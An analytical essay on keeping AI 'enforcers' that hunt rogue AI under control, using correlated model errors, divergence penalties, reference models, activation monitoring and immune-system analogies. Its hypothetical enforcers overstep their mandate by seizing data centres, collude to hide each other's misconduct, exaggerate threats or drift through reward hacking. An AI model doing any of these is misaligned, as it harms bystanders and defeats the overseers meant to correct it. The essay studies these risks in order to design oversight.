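Testing can provide only limited evidence that two enforcers will rarely fail together. By the standard calculation in the review by Littlewood and colleagues, testers need about 4,600 consecutive cases without a joint failure to be 99 per cent confident that a pair fails together in no more than one in 1,000 cases, and about 46,000 for one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent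 when the required reliability is extremely high.

### How similar language models' mistakes are

Language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with this again. But the enforcers would probably be language models themselves, and models from different companies may be less diverse than they look.

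*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

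Goel and colleagues (2025), in "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight", also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. "Artificial Hivemind" (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, reported that different models give very similar answers to questions with no single right answer.

We can't put these percentages straight into the formulas above, because Kim and colleagues' main measure is how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, whereas the formulas need the probability that both are wrong. Errors in the answer key might also cause some of the agreement, since accurate models would rightly agree on questions where the key is wrong, and this could explain part of the rise with accuracy. The models are from 2025 or earlier. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that buying from two companies produces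 independent judgements.

Shared mistakes also weaken checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, it overrated models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, which got no credit for right answers where the key was wrong. A trusted older enforcer that checks a more capable new one might likewise approve errors they share and object to good decisions it would not have reached.

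A second opinion may also help the owner of a harmless system less than expected, because a system that looks suspicious to one enforcer may well look suspicious to the next. In another test, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if each firm had ranked applicants at random. Some of the agreement between models is presumably justified, because some applicants were a poor fit for the job.

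The evidence on misconduct is somewhat more encouraging. In the two studies of copied cheating, OpenAI's models were weak in one setting and Claude Opus 4.7 was weak in the other. This pattern is consistent with a negative covariance, but the studies used different models and tasks, so they do not show that the covariance is negative for any particular pair of models.

### Rivals that report each other

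Enforcers of different designs are not necessarily rivals. If two enforcers from different companies both earn credit for kills, they share an interest in ignoring each other's false ones.

In a 2023 essay for Wired, the science-fiction writer David Brin argued for giving AI systems opposing interests. He wrote that societies have restrained powerful people mainly by setting them against one another, as courts, markets and elections do, and that the same approach could work for AI. For example, a person facing a clever lawyer hires another one. Brin proposed that AI systems should have separate, registered identities, so that others can hold each one responsible for its actions, and incentives to expose one another's misconduct. Humans would not need to understand every enforcer, as long as a rival system did and gained from reporting its misconduct to them.

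The main objection is that rivals may do better by colluding, a danger that Hendrycks also saw in his AI Leviathan. Enforcers could agree to overlook one another's seizures, or jointly exaggerate the threat to protect their budgets. Brin's scheme makes such agreements riskier because any member can betray the others. Suppose ten enforcers each have a 20 per cent chance of reporting a plot. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten stay silent is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. If they reason so similarly that they always make the same choice, it is 80 per cent. The similarity that makes enforcers fail together therefore also makes collusion easier, and similar models may arrive at the same plan without communicating.

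Humans can raise the reward for reporting, as competition authorities do with cartels by offering immunity from fines to the first firm that confesses. An enforcer that would gain more from the plot than from reporting it will still keep quiet if it trusts the others to do the same. Large rewards also encourage false accusations, particularly if the accuser receives the accused enforcer's budget. Humans would then need to investigate each accusation themselves, or ask a third enforcer that gains nothing from either outcome.

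The arrangement also needs someone who can act on the reports. In the Google DeepMind study, the agents that objected to false proofs had no one who could act on their objections.

### When diversity feeds selection

Selection can act on a mix of enforcer designs because the designs differ in lasting ways and operators can copy some more than others. It can't act on identical copies of a frozen model. An agency that uses several designs to catch drift in individual enforcers could therefore cause drift in the enforcer population as a whole.

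Suppose that three designs start with a third of the population each. One reads its mandate more broadly and clears infections faster, so operators copy it more often, and its numbers rise by 20 per cent relative to each of the others every round. It makes up 76 per cent of the population after ten rounds and 95 per cent after twenty. The chance that two enforcers picked at random have the same design rises from 33 per cent to 60 and then 90. The population as a whole now reads its mandate more broadly, and the agency has lost most of the diversity that was supposed to reveal this drift.

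Humans can prevent this by fixing each design's share regardless of its success, which stops selection among designs. Enforcement then becomes somewhat slower. If there are three designs, and one clears 1.2 cases in the time each of the others clears one, equal shares clear 11 per cent fewer cases than the fast design alone. Equal shares may also be best for catching errors. Littlewood and Miller proved that if a system works as long as any one of its versions does, and the available methods are otherwise equally good, the system is most reliable when its versions are spread as evenly as possible among the methods. With five versions and three methods, a split of two, two and one is more reliable than three, one and one.

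Fixed shares do not stop selection within a design. If each developer copies its own fastest variants, or retrains on its most successful operations, all three designs can become more expansive while each keeps a third of the total. They might drift in the same direction, as related models on Hugging Face did when developers loosened their licences. Developers could also imitate whichever rival clears the most infections, which would make the designs more alike without changing their nominal shares. Different base models should at least limit how much the designs absorb from one another's data through subliminal learning, since hidden traits pass less readily between unrelated models.

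Officials would also need a way to remove a design that turned out to be dangerous. If they removed designs for exceeding their mandate but never for being slow, they would select for restraint, but only as far as they could detect violations. Developers would have a strong reason to avoid detection, since they could lose a third of the market over a single proven violation. Removing one of three designs would also leave only two to check each other, so the agency would want a tested fourth design in reserve.

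## Sealed reference models as a fixed standard

If three enforcer designs all become more lenient together, comparing them with one another won't reveal it, so officials need to compare them with something that stays the same. A reference model is a version that humans have tested, approved and stored where no enforcer can alter it, such as on offline disks. An agency can reload it in place of enforcers that have changed, use it in training to keep new enforcers close to it, or measure how far enforcers in service have drifted from it.

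### Restoring enforcers

In the simplest use, reloading, operators delete an enforcer's weights and copy in the stored ones. To confirm that they loaded the approved version, they can check its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that in practice changes if anyone alters a single bit. If the agency publishes the hash, courts and foreign governments can check the version too. But an enforcer that controls its own machine could report the right hash while running different weights, so the check has to use hardware that the enforcer cannot access.

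The agency also needs approved versions of the instructions, notes and tools, because bad conduct can spread through these even when the weights are frozen. How often it should restore the enforcers depends on how fast they drift, as does the length of a fixed term. Each restoration also discards what the enforcers have learned, so an agency that wants them to keep learning has to constrain the learning instead.

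### Penalising divergence from the reference

Developers often train chatbots to score well on some measure while penalising them for straying from an earlier version. Applied to enforcers, the training would look for the enforcer *π* that maximises

E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* × *D*(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>ref</sub>),

where

- *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the enforcer chooses act *y* in case *x*, and *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the reference would;
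- *R*(*x*, *y*) is the score for that act, and E is the average over cases and over the enforcer's acts;
- *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[*π*(*y*|*x*)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)] over the same cases and acts, which is zero only if the two behave identically;
- *β* sets how heavily the training penalises divergence.

Suppose that the reference would seize a whole data centre in one case in a million. Training raises this to one in a hundred and leaves the proportions among all other acts unchanged. The divergence is

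0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) = 0.082 nats.

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Seizures are now 10,000 times as common, but the natural logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2, and the formula multiplies this by the new seizure rate, which is just 0.01. Even if the reference would seize a data centre only once in a trillion cases, a rise to the same 0.01 rate would result in only 0.22 nats.

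Harmless changes can incur larger penalties than harmful ones. If the reference begins half its reports with "Server" and half with "Machine", and the enforcer shifts to 90 per cent "Server", the divergence is 0.37 nats, which makes the penalty more than four times as large as the one for the seizures.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the behaviour that maximises the objective. It gives each act a probability proportional to

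*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) × exp[*R*(*x*, *y*)/*β*].

With *β* at 0.1, the enforcer's chance of seizing the data centre rises from one in a million to one in a hundred if seizure scores 0.92 more than every alternative. The chance is 50 per cent with an advantage of 1.38 and 99.8 per cent with an advantage of 2. A larger *β* would raise these thresholds, but it would also limit useful learning.

### When the reference is an imitation

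*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) studies reference models that have learned to imitate trustworthy people. Suppose no human official has ever seized a data centre. An imitator that has seen a limited number of cases can't rule seizure out, so it gives it a small probability, which training can then increase with only a small penalty. If the enforcer might seize a data centre, its divergence from the officials would be infinite, since they never do, but the penalty measures only its divergence from the imitator.

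Their main theorem concerns events without precedent, such as a new kind of outbreak. Two hypotheses fit the past equally well. One is that people will carry on as before, and the other is that they will carry on until the event and then do whatever scores highest. An ideal imitator halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to write it as a program. If the second hypothesis takes Δ more bits than the first, an agent can follow it after the event with a total divergence of at most Δ bits, however long it goes on acting. If Δ were 20, this limit would be about 14 nats, roughly the divergence produced by making a one-in-a-million act certain. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

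The theorem assumes Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that no computer can run. The conclusion that this is dangerous also assumes an agent clever enough to find the highest-scoring behaviour, and a score that gets close to its maximum only when something has gone badly wrong.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained agents to play a teacher talking to a student, with higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They capped each agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and gave them half the maximum reward. Much of the permitted divergence went on switching to silence in the first few turns, after which staying silent added very little. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred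 the original model to the 20-nat agents in 89 per cent of comparisons. The experiment shows that training can make a simple behaviour much more common with little divergence, even when the reference model seldom produces it. It doesn't show that the behaviour will be catastrophic, and the models are now old.

Cohen and colleagues advise developers to limit total divergence instead of divergence per step. This helps, but if the reference model would make a seizure in one of every million decisions, a total of 10 nats spread evenly over 1,000 decisions would still allow an enforcer about 1.6 seizures on average.

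They also propose a different kind of reference. Suppose that three plausible models of a human official give the following probabilities:

| Act | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Seize the data centre | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The new reference uses the lowest figure for each act. These figures add up to 0.80, and the reference asks a human with the remaining probability of 0.20. If one of the plausible models is accurate, an enforcer that stays close to this reference is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the official, so it would never take an act that the official would never take. Cohen and colleagues did not know how to build such a reference at a practical scale. An enforcer trained this way might also ask for help constantly during a new kind of outbreak, when humans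 would have the least time to answer.

### When a few acts earn enormous scores

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as an act's true value plus an error. They prove a result for scores that are heavy-tailed under the reference, meaning that extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. In this case, some behaviour has an average score as high as you like and a divergence from the reference as close to zero as you like, yet its true value need be no better than the reference's.

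The table shows why. In each row, training raises the probability of a score above *t* to 1/*t*, which is enough to add at least about one point to the average. The reference model's score exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³ in the heavy-tailed case and e<sup>−*t*</sup> in the other.

| Score *t* | New probability | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 nats | 0.94 nats |
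| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 nats | 1.00 nats |

An agency that scored enforcers by the number of rogue copies destroyed might face the heavy-tailed case, where a few outbreaks contain millions of copies and one reckless shutdown of a national network could outscore years of careful work. Capping the score for any one operation would prevent this, but enforcers would then have no incentive to treat a huge outbreak as more urgent than a moderate one.

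The theorem proves that such behaviour exists, but training may not find it. More reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also show that relaxing the penalty increases the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper bound. They found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers, but they accept that independence probably fails in practice. The penalty also worked in their tests, where the highest-scoring text their search found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have incurred a penalty of about 13 nats for a negligible gain.

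The Rényi divergence deals better with rare acts because it gives much more weight to acts that the reference seldom takes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Its order-2 form is the logarithm of the sum of *π*(*y*|*x*)²/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) over all acts. By this measure, the divergence is 4.6 nats for the seizures and 0.49 for the change of wording, which is a much more sensible ranking. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the average score finite under the heavy tails they study. In their experiments, it also kept the score closer to true quality than the KL penalty did.

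Neither measure shows whether a departure from the reference is good or bad. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider training in which software accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. The training record looks the same whichever accepted answers are wrong. They prove that no method relying on this record alone, including a penalty on divergence, can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking fewer right ones. Audits by someone who knows the right answer can provide the missing information. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger KL penalty reduced accuracy from 98 to 82 per cent because it kept the model closer to the reference's mix of right answers and accepted wrong ones.

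### Measuring a shift inside a model

Officials can measure drift by giving an enforcer and the reference model the same cases and comparing what they do. This method covers only the situations somebody thought to test, so researchers have also looked for drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic introduced "persona vectors". To find one, they describe a trait and collect answers from a model that display it and answers that do not. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two groups, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Projecting later activations onto the vector measures how strongly the trait is present. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), persona vectors can detect changes in behaviour caused by further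 training.

Lu and colleagues looked for a broader measure. They had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and demon, and also as the ordinary assistant. They defined an "assistant axis" that runs from the average activations in role-play to those of the ordinary assistant. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks but drifted away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the models about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis well.

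The reading moderately predicts bad behaviour. Its correlation with how often a model complied with a harmful request in the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52, so it explained roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant role, but those playing demons did more harm.

The researchers also tried to prevent drift while a model was running. Let *h* be the activations, *v* a vector of length 1 along the axis and *τ* the lowest acceptable reading. If the reading *h*·*v* falls below *τ*, their method replaces *h* with

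*h* + (*τ* − *h*·*v*)*v*,

which raises the reading to exactly *τ*. With *τ* at 5, a reading of 3 becomes 5 and a reading of 6 stays as it is. In the two models they tested this on, it cut harmful responses to prompts that assigned a malicious role by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

None of the three models was at the frontier even then, and the method needs access to a model's internals. The axis is also a poor fit for the drift that matters in enforcers, because traits near the assistant end include "calm" and "methodical", and an enforcer could have both while seizing a data centre. An agency would need a direction that separates acts within the mandate from acts beyond it. If it then kept only enforcers with good readings, it would select for any overreach that the readings miss, as with undetected ruthlessness.

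### A fixed text needs an interpreter

Officials could instead use a fixed text as the standard. Anthropic, for example, publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave. Citizens can read a text, argue about it and amend one clause at a time, whereas nobody can learn what a model permits by reading its weights. But an enforcer's actions also depend on how the text is interpreted. Two enforcers might both follow the rule "isolate confirmed infections", one treating 95 per cent confidence as confirmation and the other 70 per cent. Interpretations can also change while the words stay the same, as happened when American government lawyers narrowed the two-year limit on army funding.

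A reference model has the opposite strengths. Given the same input and settings, it produces the same range of responses every time, but it gives no reasons that anyone can rely on. An agency could use both by sealing a model together with the text and recording how the model applies each clause to a large set of cases. If enforcers later applied a clause differently, officials could see that the interpretation had changed even though the text had not. They would still have to decide which interpretation was right.

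### How to check the standard itself

Scientists faced a similar question about the kilogram. From 1889 it was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures kept near Paris in a vault that took three keys to open. Over about a century, most of the cylinder's official copies gained mass relative to it, typically around 50 micrograms. Weighing them against each other could not show whether the copies had gained mass or the cylinder had lost it. By definition the cylinder still had a mass of exactly one kilogram, so the copies had to be wrong. In 2019 scientists solved the problem by redefining the kilogram in terms of the Planck constant, a constant of nature that any well-equipped laboratory can use.

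A hash can show that a stored model has not changed at all, which no test could show for the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram. But an unchanged model may have been unsound from the beginning, and there is no constant of nature against which to check good conduct. The nearest substitute is a set of cases that people have judged independently. These include harmless systems that an enforcer must leave alone, much as the body tests new immune cells against its own molecules.

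Suppose an enforcer and the reference disagree on 300 of 10,000 cases. Reviewers can examine all 300 to see which was right. They also need to sample the other 9,700, because both may be wrong even when they agree. If both are wrong in one of every 1,000 of those cases, reviewers must check about 2,600 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one shared error. These reviews test the reference as well as the enforcer, but they are useful only while humans can judge the cases without relying on either.

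### Hidden faults, ageing and the keepers' power

A fault in the reference spreads to every enforcer restored from it, and the penalty also keeps retrained enforcers close to the faulty reference. The faulty enforcers would then measure as normal. Because the reference is stored, investigators can at least re-examine the same file years later with better tools. The agency could also keep a separate reference for each design, so that a single fault would not affect them all.

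The reference also becomes outdated as rogue lineages change. Suppose a tenth of cases now call for a tactic that the reference would use once in 1,000 times, and good enforcers should use it in 90 per cent of them. Learning this would add an average of 0.59 nats of KL divergence per case, about seven times as much as the occasional seizures. A limit on KL divergence tight enough to prevent the seizures would therefore also prevent enforcers from learning the tactic. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that the KL penalty limits how much a model can learn, and proposes steering training towards behaviour for which the score is accurate. An outdated reference is less of a problem for measurement, because officials can look at a difference and decide that it is an improvement.

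Whoever can replace the reference model can change every enforcer at once. Hendrycks warns that a powerful group or a repressive regime could build its own values into an advanced AI and become almost impossible to remove. An agency could divide control of the reference model among five keepers. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, requiring three signatures would reduce the chance of a corrupt replacement from 10 per cent with a single keeper to 0.9 per cent. Requiring all five would reduce it to 0.001 per cent, but there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one keeper was corrupt and could block a needed change. Keepers who answer to the same government are not independent, so dividing control among them would give less protection.

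A fixed reference may also preserve moral errors. Hendrycks points out that an advanced AI built in the 1960s would have absorbed the racism, sexism and hostility to gay people of its time, and that today's norms probably have deep flaws too. An enforcer with a narrow mandate has fewer values to preserve than a general adviser, but they still include judgements about how much harm to bystanders is acceptable and whether deleting an AI system can wrong it.

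Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for different moral theories. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, so no single theory controls the outcome. This makes an extreme error less likely, but sealing the parliament would also fix the number of seats each theory holds.

### Revising the reference on a schedule

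Humans can correct faults, ageing and moral errors in a reference model by approving a new one every few years, but revision can also let drift into the standard. If developers train the new reference on the logs of current enforcers, it may acquire their habits, and the next comparison will then show no change. Officials could also let drift in deliberately by adopting a looser reference after a frightening outbreak of rogue AI.

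Small revisions can also add up. Suppose each new reference seizes data centres ten times as often as the last, so that four revisions raise the rate from one case in a million to one in a hundred. No reference differs from its predecessor by more than 0.014 nats, and the four differences sum to 0.016, about a fifth of the 0.082 between the first reference and the last. A limit on each revision could therefore allow every step of a change that would exceed the limit if made all at once. The agency should keep every old reference and compare each new one with the first as well as with its predecessor. Humans would then have to explain the accumulated difference, including the parts that earlier officials had accepted.

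The agency also has to decide what happens if the keepers cannot agree on a replacement in time. If the old reference expires, enforcers must either work without an approved standard or stop working. If it stays in force, anyone who benefits from its faults can preserve them by blocking agreement. As a compromise, the agency could keep measuring drift against the old reference while officials argue about which changes to accept, but stop training new enforcers to stay close to it.

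## What the immune system shows about restraining defenders

A sealed reference model restrains enforcers by limiting how far they can change, but the immune system does almost the opposite. Microbes keep changing, so the body makes defensive cells at random, and those that recognise an invader multiply. Some of these cells can also attack the body, which has several ways of removing or suppressing them. When those methods fail, the body develops autoimmune disease, the problem Joy feared an active shield would develop.

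Two kinds of white blood cell matter most here. T cells kill infected cells or alert other defenders. B cells make antibodies, proteins that stick to a target and help destroy it. Each T or B cell carries receptors that bind to particular molecules, and its descendants inherit them. The cells therefore meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection inside a single body, but unlike worker bees, they leave no descendants outside it.

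### Two tests in the thymus

T cells mature in the thymus, a small organ behind the breastbone. Each one builds its receptor by combining gene segments at random, which could in theory produce more than 10<sup>15</sup> different receptors. With so much variety, some T cell can probably recognise an entirely new virus, but some will inevitably recognise the body's own tissue.

A new T cell is first tested for usefulness. The body's cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, in holders called MHC molecules, and a T cell that cannot bind to these holders would never detect an infection. In the thymus, new T cells encounter MHC molecules holding fragments of the body's own proteins. A T cell that binds moderately well receives a signal to survive, and one that receives no signal dies. Yates (2014), in *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection*, reports that 75 to 80 per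 cent of cells fail this test.

The second test removes T cells that bind too strongly to the body's own fragments. Many studies estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of the remaining cells survive it. Multiplying the survival rates for the two tests gives an overall rate of 4 to 12.5 per cent, but researchers widely agree that it is 5 per cent or less, so the true rates for each test are probably near the lower end. Most of the data come from mice. Deaths are also hard to count because scavenger cells remove dying T cells extremely fast, as *Modeling the Dynamics of T-Cell Development in the Thymus* explains.

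The second test works only if the thymus contains samples of what the T cells will meet elsewhere. A gene called AIRE helps to provide them by switching on other genes in certain thymus cells, which then make proteins normally made in other organs, such as insulin from the pancreas. Peterson (2025), in *AIRE's Complex Role Beyond Promiscuous Gene Expression*, estimates that these cells together use up to 85 per cent of all protein-coding genes, or 18,000 to 19,000, compared with 12,000 to 14,000 in most tissues. AIRE accounts for 3,000 to 4,000 of them. Only a small fraction of the thymus cells make insulin, and at fairly low levels, but when researchers removed insulin from these cells, immune cells invaded the insulin-producing tissue of the pancreas.

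Even with a working AIRE gene, the thymus lets some T cells that attack the body's own tissues escape. *Lymphopenia-Induced Proliferation in Aire-Deficient Mice Helps to Explain Their Autoimmunity* describes mice bred to have many T cells that attack one test protein, which the mice also made in their own tissues. The thymus deleted 75 to 97 per cent of these T cells, and only in mice with intact AIRE. At those rates, 30,000 to 250,000 of every million would escape.

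### Cells that restrain other cells

The body has a second way to restrain the immune cells that escape the first. Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell and Shimon Sakaguchi won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discovering it. The Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025) describes their discovery.

Researchers had removed the thymus from mice three days after birth, expecting a weaker immune system, but the mice developed autoimmune diseases. In the early 1980s Sakaguchi injected such mice with mature T cells from genetically identical animals and found that some of these cells protected them. He took more than a decade to identify the protective cells, now called regulatory T cells, by two proteins on their surface. Many researchers doubted him when he published in 1995, because some of the evidence for an earlier idea, "suppressor T cells", had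 turned out to be false and most of the field had given up on it.

Brunkow and Ramsdell studied a strain of mice called scurfy, whose sick males live for only a few weeks while T cells destroy their organs. They traced the disease to a fault in a gene they named Foxp3. In 2001 they showed that faults in the human version cause IPEX, a severe autoimmune disease in boys. Two years later Sakaguchi and others showed that the gene controls the development of regulatory T cells. These cells stop other T cells from attacking healthy tissue and calm the immune response once an invader has gone.

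IPEX shows that screening in the thymus is not enough. Patients have a working AIRE gene, so their thymus can still delete self-reactive T cells (those that bind to the body's own molecules). But they lack working regulatory T cells, and the self-reactive cells that escape the thymus do so much damage that the disease, if untreated, often kills in early childhood.

Faults in AIRE cause a different disease, APECED, in which the immune system attacks several organs, often including the adrenal and parathyroid glands. Patients have regulatory T cells, but these do not make up for the poor screening. The evidence is less clear-cut than for IPEX, because AIRE also helps the thymus turn some self-reactive cells into regulatory T cells instead of killing them. A fault in one gene can therefore weaken both restraints. An agency would create a similar shared weakness if it used the same incomplete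 library of harmless systems to screen its enforcers and to train the software that restrains them.

Opponents can also exploit suppressors. Tumours attract large numbers of regulatory T cells, which shield the tumours from attack. A rogue lineage might similarly learn to look like a hospital server that a suppressor protects.

### How B cells escape restraint

B cells change much more than T cells after they mature. When a B cell's receptor binds to an invader, the cell can multiply, and its receptor genes can mutate at roughly a million times the normal rate. Its descendants compete to bind the target and to get help from T cells, and the winners multiply again. Within a few weeks, this can produce antibodies that bind much more tightly.

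These mutations occur after a B cell is first screened in the bone marrow, so a line that was harmless at screening may later bind to the body. Such a line usually stays inactive or dies, partly because it gets no help from T cells. In the 1950s the immunologist Macfarlane Burnet proposed that further mutations might let some lines evade these restraints. Researchers could not test the idea properly until they could read the DNA of very small groups of cells.

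In 2020 Mandeep Singh and colleagues found such lines in four patients with a disease in which antibodies clump together at low temperatures and inflame blood vessels. The B cells that made the antibodies carried mutations known to drive lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. According to *Sjögren Disease—B Cells at the Brink*, the lines acquired these mutations before the ones that made their antibodies harmful, so the cells seem to have lost restraints before they became dangerous. *Lymphoid clonal hematopoiesis* notes that in two of the patients, only part of the line carried the lymphoma mutations, which must therefore have arisen in mature B cells. In the other two, every cell in the line had them, so they could have come from a stem cell in the bone marrow.

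Hepatitis C can cause a similar disease. In *A triad of somatic mutagenesis converges in self-reactive B cells*, Young, Singh and colleagues (2025) followed four patients as drugs cleared the virus. Before treatment, abnormal cells made up 70 to 94 per cent of each patient's memory B cells, long-lived cells that remember past infections. Each patient's dominant line carried one or two lymphoma mutations. The patients' symptoms went away, though one patient relapsed for a time. Yet 25 to 50 weeks later, the abnormal cells were about as common as before treatment. An enforcer population that grew and changed during an outbreak might likewise stay that way after it ended.

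Both studies concern rare diseases and only four patients each. *Polyclonal selection of immune checkpoint mutations in thyroid autoimmunity* (Nicola, Lawson and colleagues, 2026) examined a common disease, using thyroid tissue from 14 patients, and found many separate B cell lines that had lost the same restraints. One of the mutated genes, TNFRSF14, makes a protein through which B cells and T cells calm each other. Another, CD274, makes a protein that restrains T cells. In one patient, the researchers found 135 different mutations in TNFRSF14 and 59 in CD274. Mutations that cut the TNFRSF14 protein short were 141 times as common as expected if they gave the cells no advantage, which is strong evidence of selection.

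Almost every line made up less than 1 per cent of the cells in its sample, but at least a third of all the cells in that patient had a TNFRSF14 mutation. An agency that looked for one large group of deviant enforcers could miss this kind of drift, in which hundreds of small groups lose the same restraint independently.

Neuroscience News' *Somatic Evolution Revealed as a Primary Driver of Autoimmune Disease* notes that it is still unclear whether the mutations start the disease or only make it worse. A causal role seems plausible, because cancer drugs that block the protein made by CD274 often cause thyroid inflammation.

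Some lines had as many as four to six driver mutations, which help a cell line grow. A line would be extraordinarily unlikely to acquire them all at once. If a cell has two restraints and loses each about once in a million divisions, the chance of losing both in the same division is one in a trillion. But if a cell that has lost the first restraint multiplies into a million cells, about one of its descendants will lose the second. The process then takes about two million divisions instead of a trillion. So if escaping one check helps a line multiply, several independent checks give much less protection than their combined failure rate implies.

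### Cancers after CAR-T treatment

Doctors now engineer defensive cells too. In CAR-T therapy, they take T cells from a patient with blood cancer, add a gene for an artificial receptor that recognises the cancer, multiply the cells and return them. The T cells passed the thymus's tests with their original receptors, but the body has never tested the new one. Many of these treatments destroy healthy B cells, which carry the same target as the cancerous ones. Doctors accept this because patients can live without B cells.

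In November 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it was investigating reports of T cell cancers in treated patients. By April 2024 it had required its most prominent type of warning on all approved products of this kind (FDA, 2024). The agency said the cancers could appear within weeks of treatment and be fatal, and it called for lifelong monitoring of patients.

The regulator had counted 22 cases, according to Blood Cancers Today's *CAR T-Cell Therapies Remain Worth the Risk*. Of the 14 with adequate data, all appeared within two years of treatment, and about half in the first year. American doctors had given more than 27,000 doses by then, so there was less than one reported case per 1,000 doses, although regulators don't hear of every case.

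Laboratories had sequenced the cancers in three cases and found the artificial receptor's gene in all three. Two FDA officials concluded that the treatment was "most likely involved" in those cases. Marcela Maus, who directs a cell therapy programme in Boston, said in Healio's *FDA issues warning about risk of T-cell malignancies after CAR T-cell therapy* (2023) that it was unclear whether all the cancers came from the engineered cells or some were unrelated lymphomas. Most patients had also received chemotherapy, which can itself cause cancer. MDedge's *CAR T-Cell* reports that most specialists considered the risk no greater than the known risk of second cancers from other treatments.

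CAR-T cells resemble enforcers more closely than natural T cells do, because people modify them for a task and release them in large numbers. An enforcer that received a new tool for breaking into machines after passing its tests would also be a different system from the one tested, so the agency would need to screen it again.

### Negative selection in a computer

*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) turned the second test in the thymus into a method for detecting computer viruses. The program splits a clean file into short strings and generates other strings at random. It discards every random string that matches part of the file and keeps the rest as detectors. If a detector later matches something in the file, the file has changed. The detectors can catch a virus that nobody has seen before, because they match strings that were not in the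 original file.

Let *p* be the chance that two random strings match, *s* the number of protected strings and *f* the acceptable chance of missing a random change. A set of *k* detectors misses a change with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is about e<sup>−*pk*</sup>, so the program needs about −ln *f*/*p* detectors. A random candidate avoids all the protected strings with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*s*</sup>. Dividing by this gives the number of candidates that the program has to generate:

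*C* = −ln *f* / [*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*s*</sup>].

In one experiment, two 32-bit strings counted as a match if they agreed in eight consecutive positions, which made *p* about 0.05. With *f* at about 0.1, the program needed 46 detectors regardless of the file's size, but the number of candidates rose steeply as the file grew.

| Protected strings | Candidates predicted | Average candidates in the experiment |
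|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69 | 69 |
| 64 | 1,243 | 1,253 |
| 128 | 33,561 | 34,915 |

The growth is exponential because each extra protected string eliminates about 5 per cent of the remaining candidates. The number of candidates needed therefore doubles with every 13 or 14 strings. By the formula, 256 strings would require about 24.5 million candidates, and 1,000 would require about 10<sup>24</sup>.

A stricter matching rule requires fewer candidates. If *p* is 1/*s*, protecting 128 strings takes about 800, and the number grows roughly in proportion to *s*. But each detector then recognises fewer changes, so the program has to keep about 295 detectors instead of 46 and check them all on every scan.

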